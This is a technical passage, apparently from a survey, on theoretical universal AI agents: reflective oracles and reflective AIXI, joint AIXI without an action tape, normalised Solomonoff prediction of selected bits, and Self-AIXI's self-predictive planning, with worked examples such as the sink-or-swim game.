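Some of these programs never stop, so instead of running them, the predictor uses the oracle to imitate them with a procedure that always stops eventually. It queries the oracle at the threshold 1/2 and tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it moves the threshold to 3/4 if the answer was 1 or to 1/4 if the answer was 0, and repeats the procedure, halving the size of the move each time. If the program outputs 1 with probability 1/3, the oracle's answers are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The predictor stops at these answers with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so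 on, so it outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3.

To learn, the predictor draws a program at random according to the starting weights and computes the probability that the program would have produced the bits observed so far. It keeps the program with that probability and otherwise draws again. A program that gave the observed bits a probability of 1/2 is therefore kept twice as often as an equally weighted one that gave them 1/4, as Bayesian updating requires. The predictor then uses the program it kept to generate the next bit.

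The whole procedure is a program with access to the oracle, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain the predictor. According to Fallenstein and colleagues, its predictions converge to the true probabilities in every environment that such a program can compute. This includes an environment that always outputs the bit the predictor considers less likely. The predictor learns to give both bits a probability of 1/2, which is correct because the oracle then answers the environment's queries at random.

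Reflective AIXI applies the same change to Hutter's agent. *Single bit reflective oracles are enough*, a forum post that announced the construction, defines an environment as a program that takes the history of actions and observations as input and outputs the next bit of the next observation. The action tape remains, and Leike and colleagues, who use the same arrangement, call the actions "only contextual".

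| | AIXI | Reflective AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Programs | Programs that may query a reflective oracle |
| The agent's own actions | Input on the tape | Input on the tape |
| Missing probability | Allowed | None, because the oracle reassigns it |
| Worlds that run a copy of the agent | Outside the class | Inside the class |

Reflective AIXI can therefore predict what a copy of itself will do as another player, but it treats its own next action as a free choice. The third row also has the drawback that Martin, Everitt and Hutter's interpretation of missing probability as the chance of death no longer applies, because no probability is missing when every hypothesis predicts percepts forever.

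The larger class also revives Christiano's argument from 2011. The argument failed for exact AIXI in many worlds because no program could ignore the action tape and still compute AIXI's actions from physics. Reflective AIXI's actions are computable with the oracle, so its class contains a program that simulates the agent's computer and ignores the tape. If the rest of the world is deterministic and the agent is never indifferent between two actions, this program predicts every percept correctly, so no experiment can refute it. This is an inference from the definitions. How much harm the program would do depends, as before, on the weights of the hypotheses that respond to the tape in odd ways.

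### Computing the oracle in the limit

The fixed-point proof left open whether anyone could compute a reflective oracle, even approximately. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible queries and searches for a table of answers. At stage k, the table covers the first k queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). The algorithm runs each program in the table for k steps, counts unfinished runs as having no output, and checks whether the answers break any of the rules. If they don't, it adds another query and makes the existing answers more precise. If no extension works, it backtracks and tries another table.

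The search can't run out of tables, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass every check. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the algorithm backtracks to any given stage only finitely often, and every answer eventually stops changing.

A reflective oracle is therefore much weaker than it looks. It answers questions about programs that may never halt, but no program can decide which programs halt using whichever reflective oracle it is given. Suppose one could. Given the limit-computable oracle, a program could use this ability to calculate how the oracle answers a query about the program itself, without querying the oracle. It could then do the opposite without any randomness, which would make the oracle's answer false.

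Leike and colleagues also proved that the agent belongs to its own class. The mixture over all environments and the value of each action are computable with the oracle. The agent then chooses between two actions with one query at the threshold 1/2, as Even and Odd did. The 2016 construction allows Hutter's weights of 2^(−K). A commenter on the earlier forum post pointed out that the 2015 procedure of drawing and rejecting programs works only if the starting weights can be computed to any desired accuracy, which excludes Hutter's.

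The final query also handles exact ties between actions, which helped make AIXI so hard to compute. In reflective AIXI, the oracle may randomise exactly when actions tie. Ties still can't be detected from the estimates, but the probability of each action converges anyway.

Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better result than anyone has proved for AIXI, and call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. The result is better only for exactly optimal actions, since Leike and Hutter had already found a limit-computable version of AIXI that comes within ε of optimal. Reflective AIXI also has a different hypothesis class from AIXI, so it isn't a faster way to compute what AIXI would do.

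### Using its own forecasts

A predictor inside its own class can do things that Solomonoff's can't. Kusum considers a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule and may even come from an adversary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had found that the ordinary universal distribution can fail to learn the rule for the even bits. The true source isn't in the hypothesis class, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

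The reflective predictor learns the rule. Because its class contains the predictor itself, the class also contains a hypothesis that gives probability 1 to repetition on the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on the odd bits. The inequality behind the convergence theorem limits how much better this hypothesis can do than the predictor. Their forecasts are identical on the odd bits, so the whole difference comes from the even bits, where the hypothesis loses nothing. If the hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the predictor's total loss on the even positions is at most 200 bits, however long the sequence runs.

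If the odd bits were an agent's actions and the even bits its percepts, then by the same argument the predictor could learn how the percepts follow from the actions without learning where the actions come from, which Hutter needed a separate tape to guarantee.

### Learning to play against equals

If reflective agents know the game they are playing, they can all play optimally against one another, and their policies form a Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues prove this for every game that a program with access to the oracle can compute.

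Agents that have to learn the game may never reach an equilibrium, even though their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Suppose Even and Odd don't know that they are playing matching pennies. Even shows heads, heads, tails and repeats this forever, while Odd always shows heads. Even wins two rounds in three and would win them all by always showing heads. But each agent's prior gives a high probability to never being rewarded again if it departs from its routine. Leike and colleagues call such a prior dogmatic. Each agent learns to predict its rewards accurately but never departs from its routine, so the two never reach an equilibrium. The oracle doesn't help with Hutter's old problem of untaken actions.

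Their remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as though that environment were the true one, and then draws again. An occasional unlikely draw makes it explore. In any computable game, if all the agents do this, the probability that each is within ε of its best response converges to 1. The agents still don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

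*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) states that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. That problem concerned players who always choose the best response to their beliefs, whereas the 2016 convergence result relied on Thompson sampling. Leike and Taylor, two of the 2016 paper's three authors, also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

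The new paper separates two conditions. The weaker one is that a player's beliefs never rule out anything that can really happen, and that the player's best response belongs to the class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who meet this condition approach an ε-Nash equilibrium if they know the game and repeat it forever. They find it surprising that these players end up randomising when a game requires it, since nothing obliges a Bayesian player to do so. The stronger condition is that the true environment has a weight above zero. Players who don't know the game need this condition, and they still need Thompson sampling.

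The paper also extends reflective oracles from two symbols to any finite number of actions and percepts, and shows that the extended oracles are still limit-computable. It uses them to build an agent that predicts its own actions. All these results assume that every player and the game use the same oracle.

Meulemans and colleagues propose a variant called the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers queries about the agent's own universal mixture, rather than about individual programs as a standard reflective oracle does. The definition is still circular in the same way, because the mixture includes programs that query the oracle about the mixture. They present both versions as solutions to the grain-of-truth problem for agents that predict themselves along with the rest of the world.

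### Which oracle, and at what cost

Many different reflective oracles satisfy the definition. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each wants to choose the same side of the road as the other. The calculation for Even and Odd now gives three consistent solutions: both drivers choose left, both choose right, or both toss a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so whether the drivers always pass safely or collide half the time depends on the oracle.

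The shared oracle determines which side the drivers use, so they don't work it out by reasoning about each other or remembering earlier trips. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point for the players' beliefs. Real drivers need another source for that common knowledge, such as a traffic law.

Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the real world also contains no reflective oracles. They expect that real systems predicting one another will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, such as the result of a calculation that neither has time to finish. Reflective AIXI has no such uncertainty, because it can query the oracle about any program, however long it would take to run. Wyeth and Hutter regard the theory's reliance on unlimited computation as its one serious limitation. They say it leaves unclear how reflective AIXI would treat recursive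 self-improvement, in which an agent makes itself more intelligent and uses the gain to improve itself again.

Reflective AIXI is no better than AIXI at representing its own hardware. It can model a robot that runs a copy of its program and predict that an anvil would ruin the copy's decisions. But when it evaluates dropping an anvil on its own computer, it still writes its later actions on the tape as though the computer were intact. It also loses the Heating Up game, as AIXI does.

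## 2025: Removing the tape and predicting actions and percepts together

Reflective AIXI can predict a copy of itself, but it still reads its own actions from a tape. A more direct way to make an agent model itself is to keep ordinary programs as hypotheses, remove the tape, and use Solomonoff's universal distribution to predict the whole history, including actions. Researchers had usually assumed that such an agent would fail, and this assumption motivated the study of reflective AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter examined the assumption in 2025, after Wyeth could find no solid proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent. They called the tapeless agent "joint AIXI".

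### One distribution for the whole history

Joint AIXI treats the history a_1, e_1, a_2, e_2 and so on as a single sequence. The universal distribution gives every beginning h of that sequence the probability

ξ_U(h) = Σ w_i ν_i(h),

where each ν_i is a lower semicomputable semimeasure over histories and w_i is its starting weight. A hypothesis can now be a whole universe, in which one program computes both the agent's actions and the percepts that follow them.

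To compare its options, the agent adds each candidate action to the history and asks what percept would come next:

ξ^U(e_t | h_<t a_t) = ξ_U(h_<t a_t e_t) / ξ_U(h_<t a_t).

Here h_<t is the history before time t, and the superscript U marks the environment that results from conditioning on actions. Joint AIXI plans with Hutter's expectimax formula, but uses the product of these conditional probabilities in place of AIXI's ξ^AI.

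As with ξ^AI, the divisor is never zero, but the prediction may depend on hypotheses that the agent hardly believes. Suppose a universe with a weight of 0.999 contains the agent's computer, and the universe's physics determines that the agent will take action 1. When the agent considers action 0, that universe drops out, and the prediction depends only on the hypotheses that share the remaining 0.001. The agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits has the same problem.

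### How an action changes the weights

In AIXI, the weights of the hypotheses change only when a percept arrives. In joint AIXI they also change when the agent considers an action. To see this, write out the sum in the numerator above and split each term in two:

ξ^U(e_t | h_<t a_t) = Σ w_i ν_i(h_<t a_t e_t) / ξ_U(h_<t a_t)
= Σ [w_i ν_i(h_<t a_t) / ξ_U(h_<t a_t)] · ν_i(e_t | h_<t a_t).

The last factor is what hypothesis i predicts after the action. The part in square brackets is the weight of hypothesis i, and it contains the probability that the hypothesis gave to the action a_t itself. Compared with its weight before the action, each hypothesis's weight changes by the factor

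ν_i(a_t | h_<t) / ξ_U(a_t | h_<t).

A hypothesis therefore gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than the whole mixture did, and loses weight if it gave the action a lower one. (The formula for the new weight printed in Wyeth and Hutter's paper omits the starting weight w_i. The derivation requires it, and without it the weights would not add up to 1.)

The three environments that illustrated Hutter's formula show how much this can matter. Each hypothesis must now also give a probability to the agent's action. Suppose the copying hypothesis gives action 1 a probability of 0.1, while the other two give it 0.5. The mixture's probability for action 1 is then

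1/2 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.3,

and its probability for action 0 is 0.7.

| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Probability of action 1 | Weight given action 1 | Weight given action 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward equals the action | 1/2 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 9/14 |
| Reward is the opposite of the action | 1/4 | 0.5 | 5/12 | 5/28 |
| Reward is always 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 5/12 | 5/28 |

Suppose the agent has only one step left. Action 1 is rewarded only under the copying hypothesis, so its expected reward is 1/6 (about 0.167). Action 0 is rewarded only under the opposite hypothesis, so its expected reward is 5/28 (about 0.179), and Joint AIXI takes action 0. With the tape, the weights would have stayed at their starting values, and AIXI would have taken action 1, because its expected reward would have been 1/2, compared with 1/4 for action 0.

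The two calculations assume the same outside world. The choice reverses because the hypothesis under which action 1 is rewarded is also the one under which the agent rarely takes it. The reversal requires a large mismatch, since joint AIXI would also take action 1 if the copying hypothesis gave it a probability above about 0.11.

In this example, experience soon corrects the mistake. If the copying hypothesis is true, action 0 earns nothing, which refutes the opposite hypothesis. Suppose the agent then gets another single choice, and the two remaining hypotheses give action 1 the same probabilities as before. Action 1 is now worth about 0.42 and action 0 is worth nothing, so the agent takes action 1.

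Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI's rule a kind of evidential decision theory, because the agent treats each action it considers as evidence about which world it is in. Whether a rational agent should do this is disputed.

### When removing the tape changes nothing

If all three hypotheses had given action 1 the same probability, the update would have left every weight unchanged, and the values would have been 1/2 and 1/4 again. The difference comes from hypotheses that connect what the agent does with how the world responds, so predicting one's own actions does no harm by itself.

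Wyeth and Hutter make this exact. Take any policy π and any environment ν, each lower semicomputable, and let them interact. The probability of the resulting history is a product,

π(a_1:t || e_<t) · ν(e_1:t || a_1:t),

in which the first factor concerns only the actions and the second only the percepts. Now build a mixture over all such pairs, with a weight for each pair that is simply the weight of the policy times the weight of the environment. The whole sum then splits into a mixture of policies multiplied by a mixture of environments. When the agent conditions on an action, the policy part appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. What remains is Hutter's ξ^AI, up to a constant factor.

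So an agent without a tape predicts exactly as though it had one if it assumes that its own program and the world's program are independent. The action tape builds in that assumption, and Joint AIXI drops it. Joint AIXI's hypothesis class contains every pair of a policy and an environment, but also universes in which a single short program accounts for both. When the agent acts, the weights of these universes can shift in favour of one environment.

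### Failing to learn that a reward copies an action

Dropping the assumption also removes the guarantee that AIXI will learn to predict its percepts, because joint AIXI's actions are part of the sequence and may come from outside its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter took the tools for studying this from an older paper about classification, *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011). It describes a learner that sees a picture of a letter, guesses which letter it is, learns the answer, and then gets the next picture. The rule that connects pictures to letters may be simple even if no simple program generates the pictures. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether Solomonoff's predictor would still learn the rule in that case.

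Their test case was the sequence of repeated bits that Kusum later returned to. For some choices of the odd bits, the universal distribution M gives the correct even bit a probability that keeps dropping below some fixed number less than 1.

The proof depends on missing probability. It fixes a small threshold, say 1/1,024, and builds a string one bit at a time. It approximates M from below, and whenever the estimate for one of the two possible continuations passes the threshold, it adds the other bit. Each added bit leaves behind a branch with more than 1/1,024 of the total probability, so the string stops growing after at most 1,024 bits. At that point, neither continuation has a probability above 1/1,024.

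The string itself is much more probable than either continuation if the threshold is small enough. The procedure needs only the threshold as input, so for a threshold of 2^(−n), a program that prints the string needs little more than a description of n, which takes about 2 log n bits. As n grows, the probability of either continuation shrinks far faster than the probability of the string. Nearly all the weight on the string must therefore belong to programs that print it and then nothing more. The procedure is one such program, because after the last bit it waits forever for an estimate to pass the threshold.

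Lattimore and his coauthors join such strings, with ever smaller thresholds, into one infinite sequence, then write every bit twice. A program that stops producing output in the original sequence is easy to convert into one that stops in the doubled sequence just after the first copy of a bit. A fixed share of the probability is therefore missing at infinitely many even positions.

Wyeth and Hutter read the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts. The sequence then describes the simplest environment they could think of, in which the agent has two actions and the reward equals the action. If an adversary picks the actions, the probability joint AIXI's distribution assigns to the correct percepts falls to zero as the history grows. This probability is the product of the probabilities assigned to each correct percept in turn. If infinitely many of these are at most 0.9, say, the product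 tends to zero because no factor can exceed 1.

AIXI does not have this problem. The copying environment has some weight in ξ^AI, perhaps 2⁻²⁰, and gives the correct percepts a probability of 1 whatever the actions are, so AIXI's probability for the whole sequence of percepts never falls below that weight. The corresponding probability under ξ^U falls to zero. ξ^U therefore does not dominate ξ^AI, since domination requires one distribution to always be at least some fixed positive fraction of the other. The convergence theorem relies on this inequality.

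Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that ξ^AI doesn't dominate ξ^U either. Learning from actions should sometimes help with prediction, for instance when the same program produces both the actions and the percepts.

Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit also never falls below some positive constant, so a predictor that only had to name the more likely bit could still do well in the long run. The lost probability goes to the possibility that no bit will come. An agent that assigns no value to a future without percepts would still undervalue a reward it should regard as certain.

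It is also unclear how general the result is. Lattimore and his coauthors define M by running programs on a universal machine and say that the choice of machine doesn't matter. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, define M more broadly, as any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. They think the failure occurs for some of these semimeasures but not all.

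### Dividing out the missing probability

If missing probability causes the failure, rescaling should cure it. Solomonoff himself preferred a normalised predictor, which divides the probability of each continuation by the total for both:

M_norm(1 | x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Most later researchers used the version with missing probability because it was easier to work with. The choice made no difference in nearly all their theorems, but it matters here. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor eventually learns any computable rule that fixes some of the bits in a sequence, however the other bits arise.

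Their proof bounds the weight of the programs that break the rule. It cuts off each such program's output at the first mistake, leaving programs that each produce one finite string and stop. These programs have to determine where the string ends as well as what it contains, so they are rare compared with programs that print the same string and may continue. As the sequence gets longer, the weight of the programs that break the rule at the next bit therefore becomes negligible compared with the weight of those that follow it.

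The claim that stopping programs become negligible came from an unpublished result by four other mathematicians, which the paper cites as a private communication. Fifteen years later, Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version. They gave a different proof, so the theorem no longer depends on the unpublished one.

Wyeth and Hutter apply the theorem to agents. In a deterministic environment that never stops producing percepts, a program can compute each percept from the history and the latest action. So the percepts are the bits fixed by a computable rule, and the actions are the other bits. A normalised version of joint AIXI's distribution therefore learns every such environment, even if an adversary chooses all the actions.

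How one defines the joint distribution can determine whether the problem arises. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a distribution over complete pairs of action and percept doesn't assign a probability to a history that ends in an action. Wyeth and Hutter put actions and percepts in one alphabet, so their distribution covers these histories too. One can instead define the probability of such a history by summing over all the percepts that could complete the last pair. Dividing by that sum is the same as normalising at every percept, so under this second definition the reward that copies the action is learnable after all, although Meulemans and colleagues treat the matter as a technicality.

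### What the tape still saves

Even a normalised predictor can learn more slowly without the tape. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that its total error on the bits fixed by a rule does not always stay within a constant multiple of the length of the rule's description. Lattimore and his coauthors had hoped that it would, as it does when the whole sequence is computable.

They treat prediction as a game between two players, Alice and Bob, who each spread a limited amount of probability over a tree of possible sequences. Alice puts some of hers on branches that break the rule. Bob tries to put enough of his on branches that follow it to make Alice's share comparatively small everywhere. The players take turns and can only add probability, just as estimates of M can only rise. If Bob has a computable winning strategy and plays it against the rising estimates of M, his probabilities form a lower semicomputable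 semimeasure. M must dominate that semimeasure, so M's errors are small too. A winning strategy for Alice yields sequences on which M's errors accumulate.

Bob can keep the sum of the squared errors finite, which is enough to make the errors converge to zero. For a rule with a k-bit program, the bound is of the order of k⁴ × 4^k. For rules that label each input separately and run within a fixed time limit, it is only slightly more than k³. But Alice can make the plain sum of the errors as large as she likes, given a long enough sequence. After N steps it can reach the order of

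log N / (log log N)².

The expression grows very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant factor left out, it is about 1.8 for 2⁶⁴ steps and about 10 for 2¹⁰²⁴ steps.

These errors arise under a very simple rule, that the label is always 0. For an agent, this is a world where every percept is 0 whatever it does. If a predictor also has to account for the actions, then at unfavourable moments the actions so far can repeatedly fit hypotheses in which the next percept is 1.

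Bauwens and Kuznetsov compare this with a predictor that receives the inputs without having to predict them. They call its distribution an online semimeasure and note that Hutter's AIXI uses the same construction. This predictor needs no normalisation, and if the rule has a k-bit program, its total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant for a sequence of any length. For a 100-bit rule, the bound is about 69 plus a constant.

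Their result has a consequence for Wyeth and Hutter's comparison that neither paper draws. If the errors can add up without limit, the probability of the correct percepts can fall arbitrarily close to zero. So even after normalisation, joint AIXI's distribution does not dominate ξ^AI. Joint AIXI eventually learns every deterministic environment, but without the fixed limit on total loss that the tape provides.

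### Joint AIXI's own actions

In all these negative results an adversary picks the actions, whereas joint AIXI picks its own. Wyeth and Hutter stress that it may never pick the harmful ones. None of the harmful sequences is computable, and Lattimore's construction chooses each bit based on M's estimates. An agent that presses the same button forever in a computable, deterministic world produces a computable history, which the universal distribution learns to predict. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI would end up acting this way, or that it wouldn't. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

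The positive result covers all action sequences but only deterministic environments. If the percepts involve chance, the proof fails, because printing an unlikely percept is not a mistake and there is no natural place to cut off the program's output. Lattimore and his coauthors listed this case as an open problem in 2011, and Wyeth and Hutter doubted that the positive result would extend to it.

Kusum has since solved the corresponding problem for a predictor with a reflective oracle, using the same kind of comparison as for the repeated bits. Suppose a computable rule gives the probabilities of some of the bits, and the other bits may follow any pattern. If the rule takes 200 bits to describe, then in expectation the predictor's forecasts miss the correct probability by more than 0.1 at most about 7,000 times, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The proof depends on the oracle,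 so the question remains open for the ordinary universal distribution.

Meulemans and his coauthors judge joint AIXI by whether its beliefs contain a grain of truth. They regard a prior over whole universes as a step towards embeddedness because it lets an agent represent a dependence between its own policy and other agents. But joint AIXI's policy is probably not lower semicomputable, so even if its environment is, the history of their interaction may follow a distribution outside the hypothesis class. With the tape, only the environment had to be in the class. They conclude that joint AIXI is not a good solution for embedded agents, and note that Wyeth and Hutter never offered it as one. Their argument removes a guarantee but does not show that the agent would act badly.

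Wyeth and Hutter think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's decision to construct a separate mixture for percepts given actions. Solomonoff's distribution was already available in 2000, and using it unchanged would have been the obvious choice.

### A mixture that forgets how likely the actions were

Their paper also contains an aside about a compromise. Start with the same hypotheses about whole histories, but convert each one into an environment before mixing them. The converted hypothesis, env(ν), keeps what ν predicts about each percept after each action and discards the probabilities that ν gave to the actions:

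env(ν)(e_1:t || a_1:t) = Π ν(e_i | h_<i a_i), multiplied over the steps i from 1 to t.

The second mixture is the weighted sum of these environments, Σ w_ν env(ν). Joint AIXI mixes first and converts afterwards, so the action probabilities influence the weights before it discards them. In the second mixture, the weight of a hypothesis depends only on how well it predicted the percepts, as in AIXI. In the example with three environments, action 1 would again be worth 1/2 and action 0 would be worth 1/4.

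This mixture dominates both of the others because it contains each of them as a term with positive weight. The universal distribution ξ_U is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class, and its converted form is joint AIXI's ξ^U. If an agent chooses its actions by tossing a coin while ξ^AI supplies the percepts, the resulting distribution over histories is also in the class, and converting it discards the coin tosses and gives back ξ^AI.

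Because the second mixture dominates ξ^AI, it learns the copying environment with a limited total loss, whatever the actions are. Because it also dominates ξ^U, it never does much worse than joint AIXI in a world where learning from one's actions helps prediction. Wyeth and Hutter call it "a rather fascinating mixture". In their reading, it gives some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning but evaluates both by causal standards. One of its hypotheses updates on the agent's actions internally, but gains weight only if it predicts percepts well.

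Wyeth and Hutter mention only some of the mixture's drawbacks. A hypothesis that gives an action a probability of zero has no prediction to convert, so the definition needs an extra rule for this case. Leaving these hypotheses out would preserve both proofs, because the two distributions used in the proofs never give an action a probability of zero. The converted hypotheses may also be harder to compute than the originals, because conditional probabilities of a lower semicomputable semimeasure need not be lower semicomputable. Wyeth and Hutter do not study an agent that plans with this mixture.

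### Conditioning on a whole plan

Joint AIXI predicts the next percept from the history and the action a_t it is considering now. The prediction doesn't depend on the actions it intends to take later, even if it has already worked out what it will do at every future step. Wyeth and Hutter call this arguably short-sighted. If choosing action 1 today is evidence about the world, a plan to choose it every day is also evidence.

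Hutter's 2005 book contains an alternative to ξ^AI that can be read as an attempt to update on intended actions in advance. Wyeth and Hutter say this alternative is not a chronological semimeasure, but they have not published the proof.

The three hypotheses from the example show why conditioning on a plan is awkward. Suppose the agent has two steps, and each hypothesis gives action 1 the same probability at both steps. Conditioning on the plan "1, then 1" reduces the copying hypothesis's weight to about 0.04, because it gave that plan a probability of only 0.01. Conditioning on "1, then 0" leaves it with about 0.26. The copying hypothesis is the only one that predicts a reward after a first action of 1, so these weights are also the probabilities of a reward at the first step. The first reward would then depend on the second action, which the chronological condition forbids.

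## 2023 to 2025: Agents that predict their own later actions

In one-step planning, an agent chooses only its present action and predicts its later ones like any other event, so it doesn't have to condition on a whole plan. AIXI and the joint AIXI of Wyeth and Hutter use sequential planning, which assumes that the agent will also choose every later action optimally. The two methods can select different actions whenever the agent is uncertain about what it will do later.

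### A model of one's own habits

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero predict their own choices. They search ahead for a good move, then train themselves to predict the move the search found, which gives the next search better guesses to start from. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues observed that this worked well in practice but that researchers had little theory of when it leads to optimal behaviour. Their agent, Self-AIXI, replaces nearly all of the search with self-prediction.

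Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One, written here as ψ, covers environments and reads the actions from a tape, as in AIXI. The other, ζ, covers policies the agent might be following:

ζ(a_t | h_<t) = Σ ω_π π(a_t | h_<t).

The weight ω_π of each policy rises or falls according to how well the policy predicted the agent's past actions. Suppose there are only two policies, each with weight 1/2. One always takes action 1, and the other tosses a fair coin. The self-model ζ then gives action 1 a probability of 3/4. After the agent takes action 1, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the probability of another action 1 is 5/6.

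Self-AIXI evaluates each action by calculating its expected reward if it takes that action now, ζ chooses all its later actions, and ψ supplies the percepts. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI maximizes only over the current action, whereas AIXI also maximizes at every future step. Self-AIXI is still uncomputable if its classes are as large as AIXI's.

A chess player who used this method would pick the move that works best if she plays as usual afterwards. By her own estimate, that move is at least as good as her usual one. As better moves enter her history, her self-model starts to predict them, so she evaluates her next move on the assumption that better play will follow.

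Catt and colleagues tested the idea on five small games. They started with an existing program that approximates AIXI by simulating possible futures and choosing the later moves in them at random. They then made a second version that chose those moves with a learned self-model. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps.

| Game | Random later moves | Self-model |
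|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The self-model clearly helped in three games and made little difference in the other two. Each result comes from a single run. Both versions also searched ahead with 500 simulations per move, so the experiment shows that a self-model can guide a search, but it does not show that an agent can do without search.

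In Self-AIXI, percepts change only the weights of environments, and actions change only the weights of policies. Meulemans and colleagues therefore still count it as a dualistic agent. It has a model of itself but doesn't treat itself as part of the world. Wyeth agrees that it makes little sense as a theory of embedded agency, and notes that its inventors wanted to explain how programs learn from their own searches.

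### From one good step to a good policy

The main theorem about Self-AIXI is that it comes to perform as well as AIXI. Along the histories that Self-AIXI produces, the expected difference between the values of its policy and AIXI's policy shrinks to zero. Both values are calculated from the environment mixture, so this version of the theorem does not guarantee that either agent does well in the true environment.

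The proof begins with the self-model. If the agent's own policy has some weight in ζ, the convergence theorem applies to its actions, and ζ learns to predict them. The best single action is then hardly better than what ζ expected the agent to do, so the gain from choosing it falls below any margin β. It remains to show that a policy with almost nothing to gain from changing one action is close to optimal as a whole. Catt and colleagues show that its expected shortfall is less than

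β / (1 − γ(1 + α)),

where γ is the discount factor and α comes from an extra condition. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.001, the bound is 0.01 if α is 0 and about 0.018 if α is 0.05. If α reaches 1/9, the denominator is zero and there is no bound.

The theorem therefore needs two assumptions, and Wyeth criticises both. The first is that the agent's policy belongs to its own policy class. Catt and colleagues gave no example of such a class. They note that a mixture can always be added to the class it was built from, and suggest that the same might work for the policy. Adding a mixture ψ to its class is harmless, because mixing ψ with more of ψ still gives ψ. Adding the agent's policy to ζ changes ζ, which changes the values of the actions and may change the policy, so the added policy may no longer be the agent's policy. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same circularity for two players who keep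 adding each other's policies to their classes.

Wyeth thought reflective oracles could easily fix this, and then published the construction with colleagues. Their class contains every policy that a program with access to the oracle can follow, including a version of Self-AIXI's policy that may randomise when actions tie. The forum post *New Paper on Reflective Oracles and Grain of Truth Problem*, which announced the paper, describes this application as producing an embedded version of AIXI.

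The second assumption concerns actions the agent does not take. The shortfall after an action is the difference between the best value the agent could still achieve and the value it will get by following its policy. The assumption requires that, on average, the largest shortfall any action could leave at a given step is at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the agent's own action. Catt and colleagues call a policy that satisfies this with a small enough α "sensible off-policy", and they conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies it except in some exotic cases.

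Wyeth, who calls the condition "reasonable off-policy", finds it inscrutable and objects that it essentially assumes the conclusion. He and his coauthors also point out that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments. Later work has not shown this either. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) adopts the convergence result and adds a term to Self-AIXI's rule that pulls the self-model towards the optimal policy. Calculating that term requires the optimal policy, which Self-AIXI was designed to do without.

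### Sink or swim

Wyeth illustrates the problem with a game he credits to a forum member called Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once it is in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose the reward is 0.5 for staying, 1 for crossing and 0 for drowning, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to swimming once it has jumped.

A one-step planner values the jump at

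0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3,

so it stays. If it were in the water, it would compare swimming, worth 1, with sinking, worth 0, and it would swim. Its self-model is wrong, but the agent never finds out, because the self-model learns only from the actions the agent takes. Repeating the game every morning doesn't help. An agent that started with a 0.6 chance would jump, swim, and grow more confident each time.

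A sequential planner assumes that it will choose the best action in the water. It values the jump at 1 and jumps.

The game is also an example of what the off-policy condition excludes. Measured by the self-model, the shortfall after jumping is 0.7, since the agent could get 1 and expects 0.3. The shortfall after staying is zero, because there is nothing left to decide. Multiplying zero by 1 + α still gives zero, which is less than 0.7, so the condition fails. Wyeth says the condition amounts to assuming the agent already knows it would swim, although it has never jumped.

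Hutter's agents also failed to learn about actions they never took, but their problem was a lack of knowledge about the world. This agent knows exactly what swimming would achieve but doubts that it would swim. Wyeth therefore finds its failure more jarring, since a designer could simply make the agent plan ahead and trust itself.

But the doubt is sometimes justified. Suppose cold water disrupts the agent's circuits, so that it sinks seven times in ten whatever it decides.

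| World | One-step planner's value for jumping | Sequential planner's value for jumping | True value of jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps control in the water | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| The water disrupts its circuits | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

The sequential planner now jumps and usually drowns, because its formula can't account for the probability that it will lose control later. The recomputing agent avoids this by treating its hardware's failures as part of the environment, but an ordinary sequential planner can't. Wyeth concludes that there seem to be inherent trade-offs.

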